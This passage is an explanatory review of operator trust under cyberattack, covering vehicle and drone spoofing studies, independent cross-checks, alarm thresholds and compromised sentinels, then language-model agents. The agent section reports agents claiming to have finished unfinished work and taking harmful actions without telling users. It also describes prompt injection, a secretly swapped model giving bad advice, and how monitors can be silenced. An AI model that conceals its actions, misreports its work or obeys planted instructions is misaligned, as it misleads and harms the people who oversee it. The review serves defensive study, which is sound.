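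Unlike the missing turn signals, the changed route clearly affected people's ratings. The change was unannounced, but anyone who watched the map or the streets could see it. So an attack can reduce trust even if nobody tells people about it, as long as they can notice its effects.

Alam and colleagues suggest that once something has damaged trust, a more severe attack does little further damage in the short term. This explanation depends on the ransomware being the more severe attack, which is debatable. The ransomware interfered with the tablet and the trip, while the other attack changed where the taxi went. Passengers might reasonably have seen both as equally good reasons to distrust the taxi. An experiment with 50 people could also have missed a small difference.

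Passengers may have given lower safety ratings because they thought they could no longer call for help. The emergency button was on the tablet, and the ransomware replaced the tablet's display. If so, they were responding to a real loss of control, and a separate physical button might have made the same attack much less frightening.

### From passengers to operators

The people in these experiments had very different amounts of control.

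| Study | Participants | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 30 airline pilots | Manoeuvre, divert or switch off a system |
| Payre and colleagues | 37 drivers | Take over or let the car drive |
| Alam and colleagues | 50 taxi passengers | Ride, with an emergency button on a tablet |

Only the first group had professional training for the job they were doing. Passengers can report less trust, but their ratings don't show what a trained operator would do with a command log, a stop button and a colleague to call. Such an operator might find out sooner what the intruder controls, but years of experience with a system that has always worked could make them slower to suspect an attack. The officers supervising a truck in Gay and colleagues' experiment were trained military personnel, and some still over-relied on the system.

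The taxi passengers were mostly in their twenties, and 80% had a master's or doctoral degree. People who are older or use computers less might have understood the ransom message differently.

Simulators also remove the danger. Some of Payre's drivers said the hacking did not feel real, and nobody expected to lose £200. Without danger, people could be too calm, but they could also be more willing to try taking over, because a crash would not hurt them. The takeover rates could therefore be higher or lower than they would be on a real motorway.

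### What the company did before and after

An operator who can't inspect a system has to rely partly on the company behind it. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues tested how the company's preparation for an attack and its response afterwards affect trust. They ran two online experiments in the UK, with 163 and 155 people, and one in Japan with 155.

Participants read a review that gave a self-driving car star ratings for ten features, including a rating of 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 out of 5 for cyber readiness. They then watched an animation in which the car dealt with a slow bus four times without trouble. The fifth time, the dashboard malfunctioned and warning sounds played, and the researchers told participants that this was a cyberattack. Participants then read four statements describing either a good or a poor response by the company. They rated their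 trust from 0 to 100 after reading the review and again at the end.

| | Car, before | Car, good response | Car, poor response | Company, good response | Company, poor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK, first experiment** | 80 | 44 | 25 | 48 | 18 |
| **UK, second experiment** | 76 | 38 | 26 | 38 | 20 |
| **Japan** | 66 | 44 | 28 | 48 | 27 |

Trust in the car fell sharply however the company responded, but it ended higher when the company responded well. The response affected trust in the company more than trust in the car. This makes sense because an honest, well-organised response is direct evidence about the company but only indirect evidence about the car's software.

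These figures don't show that a good response repairs trust. Every group heard about a response before the experiment ended, so part or all of the gap could be due to a poor response lowering trust further. If that is the main cause, an operator's employer may gain little by improving an adequate response.

The readiness rating had less lasting influence. In the first experiment, it affected participants' initial trust in the company but not in the car. Several participants said they had not understood what "cyber" meant, and participants overall ranked the rating last among the ten features. When Marcinkiewicz and colleagues added definitions to the later experiments, participants in both countries ranked it fifth, and a higher rating increased initial trust in the car as well as the company.

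Most of that advantage disappeared while the car drove normally. It partly returned after the attack, and at the end of the second British experiment, people who had seen the lowest rating trusted the car about half as much as the corresponding Japanese group did (20 against 37). People seem to have treated the rating like other evidence they get before use, giving it less weight once they could watch the car. Some then remembered it when the car failed in the way the rating was meant to warn them about.

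A poor response also made people more likely to say that the company was the most to blame for the attack. This judgement can be reasonable. Although the response cannot have caused the attack, a careless one may be evidence, though not proof, that the company was also careless beforehand.

In the first experiment, participants' trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly, from 37 to 41, but their stated willingness to use one fell from 50 to 43. Four uneventful encounters with a bus may have reassured people about how such cars drive, while the attack may have reminded them of another reason not to use one. Measuring only trust would have missed the fall in willingness.

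### Recovery after an attack

Operators may want to see the system work again, not just hear the company's response, before they trust it. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2024 simulator experiment by Lim and others, published in *Human Factors*, in which trust in the car dropped sharply after a cyberattack. Trust recovered only partly, even though the car then drove without a fault. Telling participants about a fix did not significantly restore it.

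Trust often recovers only partly after ordinary errors too, so incomplete recovery after an attack doesn't by itself show that attacks do more lasting damage than faults.

Operators nevertheless have good reason to regain trust more slowly after an attack than after a fault, because trouble-free drives are weaker evidence that the repair worked. Suppose a vehicle returns to service and the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the repair failed. Problems occur on 1% of drives if the vehicle is sound, 50% if the original fault is still present, and 10% if an intruder is still there and prefers to wait.

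| Faultless drives since the repair | Chance that the fault remains | Chance that the intruder remains |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20% | 20% |
| **1** | 11% | 19% |
| **5** | 0.8% | 13% |
| **20** | Almost zero | 4% |

One faultless drive is useful evidence after a fault but very weak evidence after an attack. Participants whose trust stayed low after such a drive may therefore have been reasonable, whether or not they reasoned this way. If an intruder never caused a visible problem, the second figure would stay close to 20%, however long the operator waited.

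News of a fix may show that the company has closed the intruder's way in, but the intruder could have left other changes behind or have a second way in. The operator also has to trust whoever announces the fix, which will be harder if the company responded badly to the attack. This is one reason why the company's response may affect the recovery of trust even if the repair is sound.

Low trust can still become a problem if it lasts. An operator who refuses to use the vehicle after an independent examination has shown that it is uncompromised and its software is genuine may be giving up a good vehicle. None of the experiments on drivers or passengers described here tested this, because they offered people either more driving or reassurance, and neither could rule out an intruder who was waiting to act.

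Researchers could directly compare how trust recovers after attacks and faults by showing everyone the same failure, then telling half that a part had worn out and the other half that an intruder was responsible. Both groups would then supervise the same faultless drives, and some people in each group would also see the results of an independent inspection. If trust after the attack recovered mainly in those people, the slow recovery would look like sound judgement. If trust stayed low even with good evidence that the intruder had gone, operators would need help returning to a system that was trustworthy again.

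## Checking a system through independent evidence

A check is *independent* only to the extent that an attacker who controls the system does not also control the check. For example, an operator who doubts the position on a map can't check it by opening a second map that uses the same receiver, because both maps will show the same position even if it is wrong.

Backup equipment can fail this test even when it protects well against faults. Two identical receivers rarely break down at the same moment, but one false signal can deceive both. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo et al., 2025) lists added redundancy among the ways to limit the harm from attacks on drones. A backup helps only if the attacker can't reach it by the same route as the main equipment.

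Whether evidence is independent also depends on the kind of attack. False satellite signals don't alter what a drone's camera sees, so the video is a good check on the drone's reported position. An intruder in the drone's computer might falsify the position and also replace the video, perhaps with a recording, as Stuxnet did with sensor readings.

### From a second screen to direct sight

The table grades some ways to check a position that may come from false satellite signals, roughly from weakest to strongest.

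| Check | What it shares with the reported position | What else the attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Second display fed by the same receiver** | Everything | Nothing |
| **The receiver's test of its own signals** | The signals | Make the false signals agree with each other |
| **A second satellite system** | Similar frequencies and weak signals | Imitate that system too |
| **Distances to neighbouring drones** | Possibly the neighbours' own satellite positions | Deceive the neighbours or falsify the distances |
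| **Inertial navigation** | Nothing, unless satellite positions correct it | Tamper with the equipment |
| **Live video compared with a map** | The vehicle's computer and radio link | Replace the video |
| **Seeing the vehicle directly** | Nothing | Bring the vehicle to where the map shows it |

Many receivers compare measurements from more satellites than they need, and alert the pilot if the measurements disagree too much. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* relays a warning from a flight-software company that a sophisticated attacker who reproduces the satellites' geometry can sometimes evade this test. The company recommends combining several sources, including inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's acceleration and rotation. Its errors grow with time, so it is better at revealing a sudden jump in the satellite-derived position than a slow drift over many hours.

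Satellite navigation systems are only partly independent of one another. The Nautical Institute's *GNSS disruption*, advice for ships' officers, recommends treating GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou as a single source, because all four use common frequency bands and weak signals. *Drones in Distress* (2019) proposes that a drone work out its location from the real locations of its neighbours and its distance from each. This method defeats an attacker who targets one drone, but it fails if the attacker's signal reaches the whole group.

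Agreement between instruments can mislead if they share a source. Professional Pilot, an aviation magazine, describes flights on which many systems showed the aircraft at ground level, hundreds of miles from its true position. A crew that counted each system as separate evidence would be very confident in the wrong position.

Disagreement between instruments is often more useful. *GNSS disruption at sea*, from the ship insurer UK P&I Club, lists several mismatches officers should look for, such as a depth reading that doesn't match the chart, or a difference between the ship's speed over the ground and its speed through the water. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since an ordinary current also makes those two speeds differ.

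### Comparing the camera with the map

In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (2018), Zhu, Elfar and colleagues at Duke University tested whether people can use a drone's camera to detect false satellite signals. Thirty-six people supervised simulated drones while counting road intersections and steering around hazards. When a drone came under attack, it turned 30 to 60 degrees off course, while the map continued to show the false position. A notification of a possible attack appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. The participant could then compare the video with the map and decide whether to override the drone and send it home.

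Each participant completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and six notifications, the other with six drones and nine notifications. Seven of the 15 notifications were false alarms. Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms, without any formal training in detection. In 65% of sessions, they were right more than 80% of the time.

Twelve of the 36 participants, or a third, lost at least one drone. Zhu and colleagues give this as 17% of participants, but that figure matches 12 of the 72 sessions.

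Supervising more drones did not detectably affect how well people recognised attacks. But total damage from hazards rose from 9.6 to 31.4. Doubling the number of drones doesn't fully explain this increase, because damage per drone also rose, from 3.2 to 5.2. Participants may have kept up their security checks at the expense of navigation. By contrast, *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Stutts, 2020) found that task load affected the accuracy of responses to cyber events, and that people took significantly longer to respond to these events. In both studies, people who played video games did better.

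Participants who spent longer on detection were right less often (*r* = −0.38). Zhu and colleagues suggest that early detection is better, but hard cases could have both taken longer and produced more mistakes. If so, telling operators to decide faster would lead to more errors.

The type of landmark may also matter. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, counted 641 attempts to check a location.

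| What participants compared | Share of attempts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Road patterns** | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| **Terrain, such as a coastline** | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| **Landmarks, such as distinctive buildings** | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Comparisons using roads did best, but if the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large between roads and everything else about one time in ten. Participants also chose what to compare, so they may have used roads where the view was easiest to recognise. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) examined the order of people's actions and found two dominant strategies, with no significant difference between them in correct detection. These papers analyse the same 36 people, so their agreement is not a replication.

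A notification always told participants in the experiment when to look, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed an attack unprompted. The experiment also used only sharp drone turns and genuine video.

Operators can sometimes make a check more informative by acting. Zhu and colleagues note that someone who receives a notification can steer the drone towards a place where a false position would be easier to spot. Muniraj and Farhood apply a similar idea to a small aircraft. Much as in dynamic watermarking, they add test signals to its commands to reveal attacks on the actuators that move its control surfaces.

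### When to check

If an attacker shifts a drone's course gradually, a camera check can come too early or too late. Early on, the true and reported positions are close together and may look alike on camera. Later they are easier to tell apart, but the attacker may already have steered the drone into danger.

*Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) models the problem as a game in which a drone crosses a map divided into squares while avoiding known hazards. At each step, an attacker can divert the drone slightly, for example to the north-east or north-west when it tries to fly north. The diversion goes undetected until the operator finds the drone's true position by comparing its video with the map. The chance of finding it depends on both the true and the reported position.

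A useful plan can't depend on the attacker's moves, because the drone doesn't know them. The researchers therefore changed the order of play so that the drone makes all its moves up to the next check before the attacker makes the matching moves. Software searches for the route and check time that give the best chance of locating the drone before it reaches a hazard, whatever the attacker does.

The best time to check depended on when an attack could begin. On a map of 64 squares, the best time was the fourth step if attacks could start after the second step, and the third step if they could start after the first. The plan needed at least three checks to guarantee any chance of reaching the target. With three checks, the chance was between 33.7% and 94.4%, depending on what the attacker did.

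To make the model more realistic, Elfar and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of places and asked how similar the two places in each pair looked. They used the answers to predict how often an operator would correctly tell whether the map and video matched. On a map of 100 squares, the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target.

These guarantees are cautious in that they allow for an attacker who knows the drone's route in advance. They are optimistic in other respects, because the model did not let the attacker act during the first stage, left out the operator's skill and workload, and assumed that repeating a check would not change its chance of success.

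Time pressure may be a particular problem. Elfar and colleagues asked people which of two places was less likely to be confused with a target. People with enough time chose places that a drone under attack could reach from the safer planned route. Those with little time showed no clear preference and said they had not been able to inspect both pictures. The test supports the choice of route if operators have enough time, but it doesn't show whether the schedule would detect more attacks on a real mission.

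### What an alarm is worth

Even an independent check makes mistakes. Suppose that there is a 1% chance that a vehicle is compromised. A sentinel catches 80% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of checks on a sound vehicle. In 10,000 such checks, the average results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compromised** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Sound** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
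| **Chance of compromise** | 14% | 0.2% | 1% |

An alarm therefore raises the chance of compromise from 1% to about 14%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%. Most alarms are still false, because there are 99 uncompromised vehicles for every compromised one.

In the Duke study, more than half of the notifications were real, so when participants decided that an attack had occurred, they were right about 85% of the time. If only 1% of the drones had been under attack and people had made errors at the same rates, those decisions would have been right about 5% of the time. In practice, people who expect few attacks would probably report fewer, so they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

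A second check can help a great deal after an alarm. If an operator compares the video with the map as accurately as the Duke participants did, the 14% chance of compromise changes to:

- 44% if they decide that the vehicle is in the wrong place
- 4% if they decide that it is in the right place.

This calculation assumes the two checks' errors are independent. If the sentinel and the operator both relied on the same video, the second result would add much less evidence. A second display that only repeated the sentinel's alarm would leave the chance at 14%.

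### When to stop

Whether a 14% chance justifies stopping depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance of compromise, *C*f the cost of a needless stop and *C*m the cost of a missed attack, over and above the cost of stopping in time. Carrying on costs *pC*m on average, and stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C*f. The operator should stop when carrying on costs more, which happens when:

*p* > *C*f / (*C*f + *C*m)

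If a needless stop costs 1 and a missed attack costs 20, the threshold is:

1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 4.8%

The operator should stop after an alarm, when the chance that the vehicle is compromised is 14%, and carry on after a clean result, when it is 0.2%. If video checked after an alarm suggests that the vehicle is where it should be, the chance falls to about 4%. That is just under the threshold for stopping, so a small change in any of the figures could reverse the decision.

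An operator who follows this rule will make many stops that turn out to be needless. Of the 575 alarms in the table, 495 are false, and stopping for them costs 1 each, or 495 in total. Ignoring all 575 would let 80 attacks go ahead at a cost of 20 each, or 1,600 in total. A manager who judged the operator only by the proportion of needless stops would encourage the operator to ignore alarms, even though that costs more.

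The same figures can be used to estimate how long a check should take. Without the sentinel, the operator would carry on, with an average loss equal to 0.2 of a needless stop. With it, the average loss is 0.04 from missed attacks and about 0.05 from needless stops, or 0.09 in total. The check therefore saves about 0.11 of a needless stop. If a needless stop loses an hour, the operator could spend up to six or seven minutes on each check before losing more time than it saved. The limit would be lower for an operator with several other vehicles to watch.

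### When the prior is a guess

Few operators have enough experience of attacks to know that the chance of compromise is 1%. It is more useful to ask how far from 1% the chance would have to be to change the decision.

| Chance before the check | After an alarm | After a clean result | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 1.6% | 0.02% | Carry on either way |
| **1%** | 14% | 0.2% | Stop only after an alarm |
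| **5%** | 46% | 1.1% | Stop only after an alarm |
| **20%** | 80% | 5.0% | Stop either way |

With these costs and error rates, the sentinel's result changes the decision only if the initial chance of compromise is between about 0.3% and 19%. The operator doesn't need a precise estimate within that range. If the chance is lower, an alarm alone doesn't justify stopping, but it may justify a second check. If the chance is higher, the operator needs a more reliable check before continuing.

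Local information can help an operator estimate how likely interference is. Admiralty (2025) advises navigators to assess this likelihood when planning a voyage, based on how close the route passes to known areas of disturbance. A ship's officer could then check the position more often in those areas. Knowing where they are is little help in judging whether an intruder has targeted one particular ship.

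The harm from a missed attack may be even harder to estimate. If it were 1,000 times the harm from a needless stop, the threshold would be about 0.1%, and even a clean result from this sentinel would not be good enough. A vehicle that could kill bystanders may need several independent checks before it moves.

### Attacks on the sentinel

Some drone operators asked how they would know if a sentinel was under attack. They had identified a serious weakness in the calculation, because the 80% detection rate applies only while the sentinel works as designed.

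Kim and colleagues planned their drone experiment with the sentinel on a separate computer from the ground control system. In their scenario, malicious software changes the drone's waypoints while an attack on the ground display hides the change. A sentinel on another computer could still detect the change. But this sentinel estimates the chance of an attack from *telemetry*, the data the drone sends back. If the attacker also falsified that data to make it consistent, the sentinel would raise no alarm, even if it analysed the data correctly.

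Suppose half of the attackers who can take over the vehicle can also silence the sentinel. It then catches 40% of attacks instead of 80%. An alarm raises the chance of compromise from 1% to only 7%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.6%. If every attacker could silence attack alarms while leaving the usual 5% false-alarm rate unchanged, the chance would stay at 1% whatever the sentinel reported.

An attacker might instead make the sentinel raise false alarms about the vehicle until the operator ignores it, even when it detects a real attack. An operator who discovers that someone caused the false alarms has reason to suspect that the intruder reached the vehicle as well.

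Adding a second sentinel to watch the first helps only if the second is harder for the same attacker to reach, since otherwise both could fail together. At some point the operator needs evidence from outside the network, such as a report from a colleague who can see the vehicle. Outside evidence matters most when there is no alarm, because some officers in the truck experiment over-relied on the system when their sentinel missed an attack.

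Even a sound monitoring system can do harm if operators defer to it completely. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a method that can reveal such deference, recording each operator's decision before and after they see advice from an intrusion detection system. One measure is how much people benefit from relying on correct advice, and the other is how much they benefit from keeping their own correct judgement when the advice is wrong. Someone who always accepted the advice would score very well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

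### Trusting some functions and not others

An attack on one function doesn't always make the rest untrustworthy. How far doubt should spread depends on what the attacker can reach.

| Function of a ground vehicle | False satellite signals from outside | Intruder in the main computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Position on the map** | Doubt it | Doubt it |
| **Automatic return to base** | Doubt it if it uses satellite positions | Doubt it |
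| **Camera video** | Keep using it | Check it against another view |
| **Motor temperature** | Keep using it | Check it with a separate sensor |
| **Stop button on a separate circuit** | Keep using it | Keep using it if the intruder can't reach the circuit |

The drivers who saw a ransom demand on a touchscreen faced this problem without knowing which column applied to them. If an operator can't tell either, it is safer to assume the right-hand column applies until someone has checked.

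Evidence is mixed on whether people can divide their trust in this way. Operators have kept their trust in one controller while another failed, but in Shaw's experiment, people who received no feedback gave all four aircraft much the same rating although one was faulty. Many displays show position and motor temperature side by side as if they were equally reliable. An interface could help by showing which functions share a sensor, computer or radio link.

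### Fallback modes

Once an operator doubts a function, they need a way to continue without it. Kim and colleagues set out recovery options that depend on which part of the drone the attacker has damaged. If the navigation module is damaged, the pilot can replace it with a backup and, as a precaution, switch the drone's internal communications to another channel. If the guidance module, which follows the planned route, is damaged, the pilot can reset the software and upload the original plan or a different one, or guide the drone by hand. Broader options include landing, calling in another drone and abandoning the mission.

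For some options, the planned sentinel would estimate how much of the drone's function would return and how long recovery would take, with a margin of error. Pilots could test a recovery before relying on it. The test would take time, but the delay could be well worth it if pilots would otherwise upload a good flight plan to a computer that an intruder still controlled.

A fallback has to work without the compromised part. Sending a drone home is useless if it navigates by the same false signals that sent it off course. Manual steering doesn't use those signals, but it depends on the radio link and a camera, and operators who rarely steer by hand may do it badly.

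Partial measures can also be cheaper than stopping. The Nautical Institute advises calling the captain immediately if there is any doubt about the position, and considering whether to slow or stop the ship. Suppose that slowing a ground vehicle needlessly costs 0.2, compared with 1 for a needless stop, and prevents half of the 20 units of harm from an attack. The best response is then to:

- carry on if the chance of compromise is below about 2%
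- slow down if it is between 2% and 7%
- stop if it is higher.

If the video looks normal after an alarm but there is still a 4% chance of compromise, the vehicle should slow down to give the operator time for another check. An aircraft has fewer such options because it can't stop in mid-air, so its crew need to decide in advance which instruments they will use if they lose confidence in the satellite position.

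### Training people to cross-check

The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* warns that satellite navigation can give dangerously misleading positions without raising an alarm. It recommends that sailors keep up traditional navigation skills, ideally through simulator training. Sailors can use these skills to check the ship's receiver, because a visual bearing on a lighthouse doesn't depend on it.

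Kurt and Farag, in *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents*, tested a related measure with seafarers who faced false satellite positions in a simulator. One group received an intervention to improve their awareness of the situation. Compared with a control group, they made more independent checks, relied less on the main electronic display, performed better overall and completed a higher proportion of safe passages. Although they reported more suspicion, their stress and workload were lower.

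This is better evidence than a survey of what people think would help, because the researchers measured where seafarers looked and how well they navigated. But they studied only behaviour under attack, so the results don't show what drawbacks such training would have on ordinary voyages. A fair test would include many uneventful voyages and a few attacks, and measure needless stops as well as safe passages.

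## Trust in language-model agents that may be compromised

A ship's officer can check a satellite position against a lighthouse, but an engineer who supervises a software agent may have no such independent source, because most of what they know about the agent's work comes from messages the agent wrote.

A *language model* predicts what text comes next, using patterns learned from very large amounts of text. A *language-model agent* connects such a model to tools, so the model's output can run commands, edit files, send emails or make purchases. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix a fault in a company's booking software. The agent reads the code and a few web pages about the fault, changes some files, runs the tests and writes a summary of what it did.

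### How text can redirect an agent

The model receives the engineer's request and the web pages as a single stream of text, so it may act on an instruction planted in one of those pages as if it were part of the request. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV for a recruiter's software to approve them.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. Developers can remove the cause of SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, because a database can keep instructions separate from data. A language model doesn't separate them and only predicts the next piece of text. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely. He advises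 developers to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do, and to consider whether a language model is suitable if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Prompt-injection detectors help only partly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested them on 38,675 pairs of web pages, each with an attack and a harmless control. The pairs were built mainly from injections found on real websites. Even strong detectors wrongly flagged many harmless pages. Models also sometimes followed planted instructions that they had correctly identified as attacks, so an agent that reports an attack may still have followed it.

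David C puts more weight on ordinary software that limits what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. He favours a simple rule that an agent handling text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then be unable to make payments. Such limits also help operators, who need not be sure that an agent is sound if they know it could do little harm.

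As with false satellite signals, the attack comes through the inputs and leaves the software unchanged, so checking that the software is authentic won't reveal it. The compromise may also end with the current task if the agent doesn't save the planted text anywhere, so an operator has to consider the agent's integrity separately for each task.

### What differs from a vehicle or a plant

Sensors measure a vehicle's position and motor temperature, but the model that does an agent's work also writes the summary of it. Text that redirects the agent may also change this summary, so an attacker may not need to replay readings the way Stuxnet did.

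The wording of an agent's summary gives operators little help in deciding whether to trust it. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that a model's explanation may not match the process that produced the result. Current models also write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for what they write, whereas people often say when they don't know something.

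Agents can also leave out important facts even when nobody has attacked them. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen on tasks where the evidence of harm appeared only on the screen. The table shows how often the agents took the harmful action in three sets of runs.

| | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acted and told the user nothing** | 76.7% | 50.3% | 14.5% |
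| **Acted and told the user** | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

An operator who relied on the agents' messages would have missed at least 95% of the harmful actions in every set.

In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). A log of the agent's commands would be better evidence than its summary, provided the agent can't edit the log, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

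An agent's past success is also a weaker guide than a vehicle's, because its tasks vary so much. Fifty repaired faults are little evidence that it can handle a customer's refund. They are even weaker evidence that it resists prompt injection, which shows only when the agent reads a planted instruction. Suppose that one web page in 1,000 contains such an instruction, and that an agent obeys every one it meets. It still has about a 61% chance of reading 500 pages without trouble:

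0.999^500 ≈ 0.606

If an operator initially thought the agent was equally likely to obey all planted instructions or none, 500 trouble-free pages would lower the probability that it obeyed them all from 50% to only about 38%.

Developers also replace models often, sometimes without changing anything the operator can see. After each replacement, operators need to form trust again, as they do after an update to a vehicle's route planner. Many operators also spread their experience over several agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 74% of developers used at least three agents, and the median developer had used agents for only 12 months.

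### Approvals and interruptions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The operator can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, going from about 5% of its work steps to about 9% over the same range.

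Anthropic describes the change in approvals as a steady accumulation of trust, but cautions that some users may just be changing the settings to suit a preference they already had, since Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data.

Experienced users may interrupt more often because they have switched approvals off and can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission, rather than because they watch more closely. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people watched less, as the research on complacency would suggest. The figures also do not show whether people interrupted the right steps.

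Approval rates have the same problem. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, reports second-hand that users approve 93% of permission requests. That rate could be exactly right if 93% of the requests were harmless, even though it looks careless. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) suggests a better test, planting forbidden requests among the ordinary ones and measuring how many of them reviewers reject.

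In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that deletes data or reads a password file may leave no trace in the code.

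Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions without close review may experience more incidents themselves, so the difference doesn't show that knowing of incidents makes people careless.

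Agents' requests for approval can be too frequent or too unclear for users to review them well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that the most common kind of request, a raw command on a single line, gives the user the least information to base a decision on.

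Some developers have another model review an agent's actions before interrupting the user. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. These are the company's own figures, and a low interruption rate is good only if the reviewer also catches harmful actions.

### Whether people notice

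Few controlled experiments have tested whether people notice that someone has tampered with a language model they are using. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) report one in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They asked 15 people to set up the security of a Windows computer with help from a chatbot. After the chatbot had given good advice on three tasks, the researchers secretly replaced its model with one they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

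Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. The sample was small, so the true share of people who would follow at least some of it could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Participants trusted the advice less when it conflicted with what they knew, as with screen locks. They generally accepted advice to run several antivirus programs at once because the chatbot's false justification matched their own beliefs.

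Some participants may have doubted the chatbot's bad advice but followed it anyway, because the task instructions told them to act on it and they had no internet access to check it. Following the advice therefore doesn't show that they failed to notice it was bad, as the study's title suggests they did. Because the chatbot only gave advice, participants carried out every step themselves and had more chances to notice a problem than someone whose agent works alone.

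Other experiments gave people a faulty or wayward system without an attacker.

| Study | People | What went wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit and colleagues | 15 | Chatbot secretly altered to give bad advice | 12 followed at least some of it |
| Yan | 113 | Agent asked to go beyond its task | Those who approved every action let through 40% of these requests |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Coding agent made hidden errors | Left 61% of the errors unresolved |
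| Jones and colleagues | Four experiments | Chatbot argued for wrong answers | Without feedback, it still persuaded people 48% of the time |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages.

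One group approved or refused every action, and approved 40% of the seven unnecessary ones. A second group saw only the ten actions that a reviewing model had passed on to them, including all seven unnecessary ones. Seeing fewer requests did not make people stricter, as this group approved 46% of the unnecessary actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, but chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unnecessary actions.

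Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the first group's rate falls from 40% to 32%. Still, an attacker may need only one success. If an operator approves 40% of harmful requests and judges each one independently, at least one of three will get through about 78% of the time:

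1 − 0.6^3 = 0.784

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had participants use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants resolved just 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the tasks where they did not resolve the error, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

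Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden errors and beginners resolved 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they resolved the error, but they may have spent part of that time repairing it.

Participants were more vigilant after a visible failure, but only briefly. They resolved half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure (12 of 24), but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern holds, a failed attack may do little to reduce a later one's chance of success, provided the attacker waits for one uneventful task in between.

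The result also leaves open how people learn about a system whose mistakes they can't see. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five hard questions with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the chatbot's record made no reliable difference.

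People's reliance tended to start high and fall only when they saw evidence of errors. High initial reliance is a poor starting point for supervising a new model, especially in work where people learn the correct answer late or never.

### A second model as a sentinel

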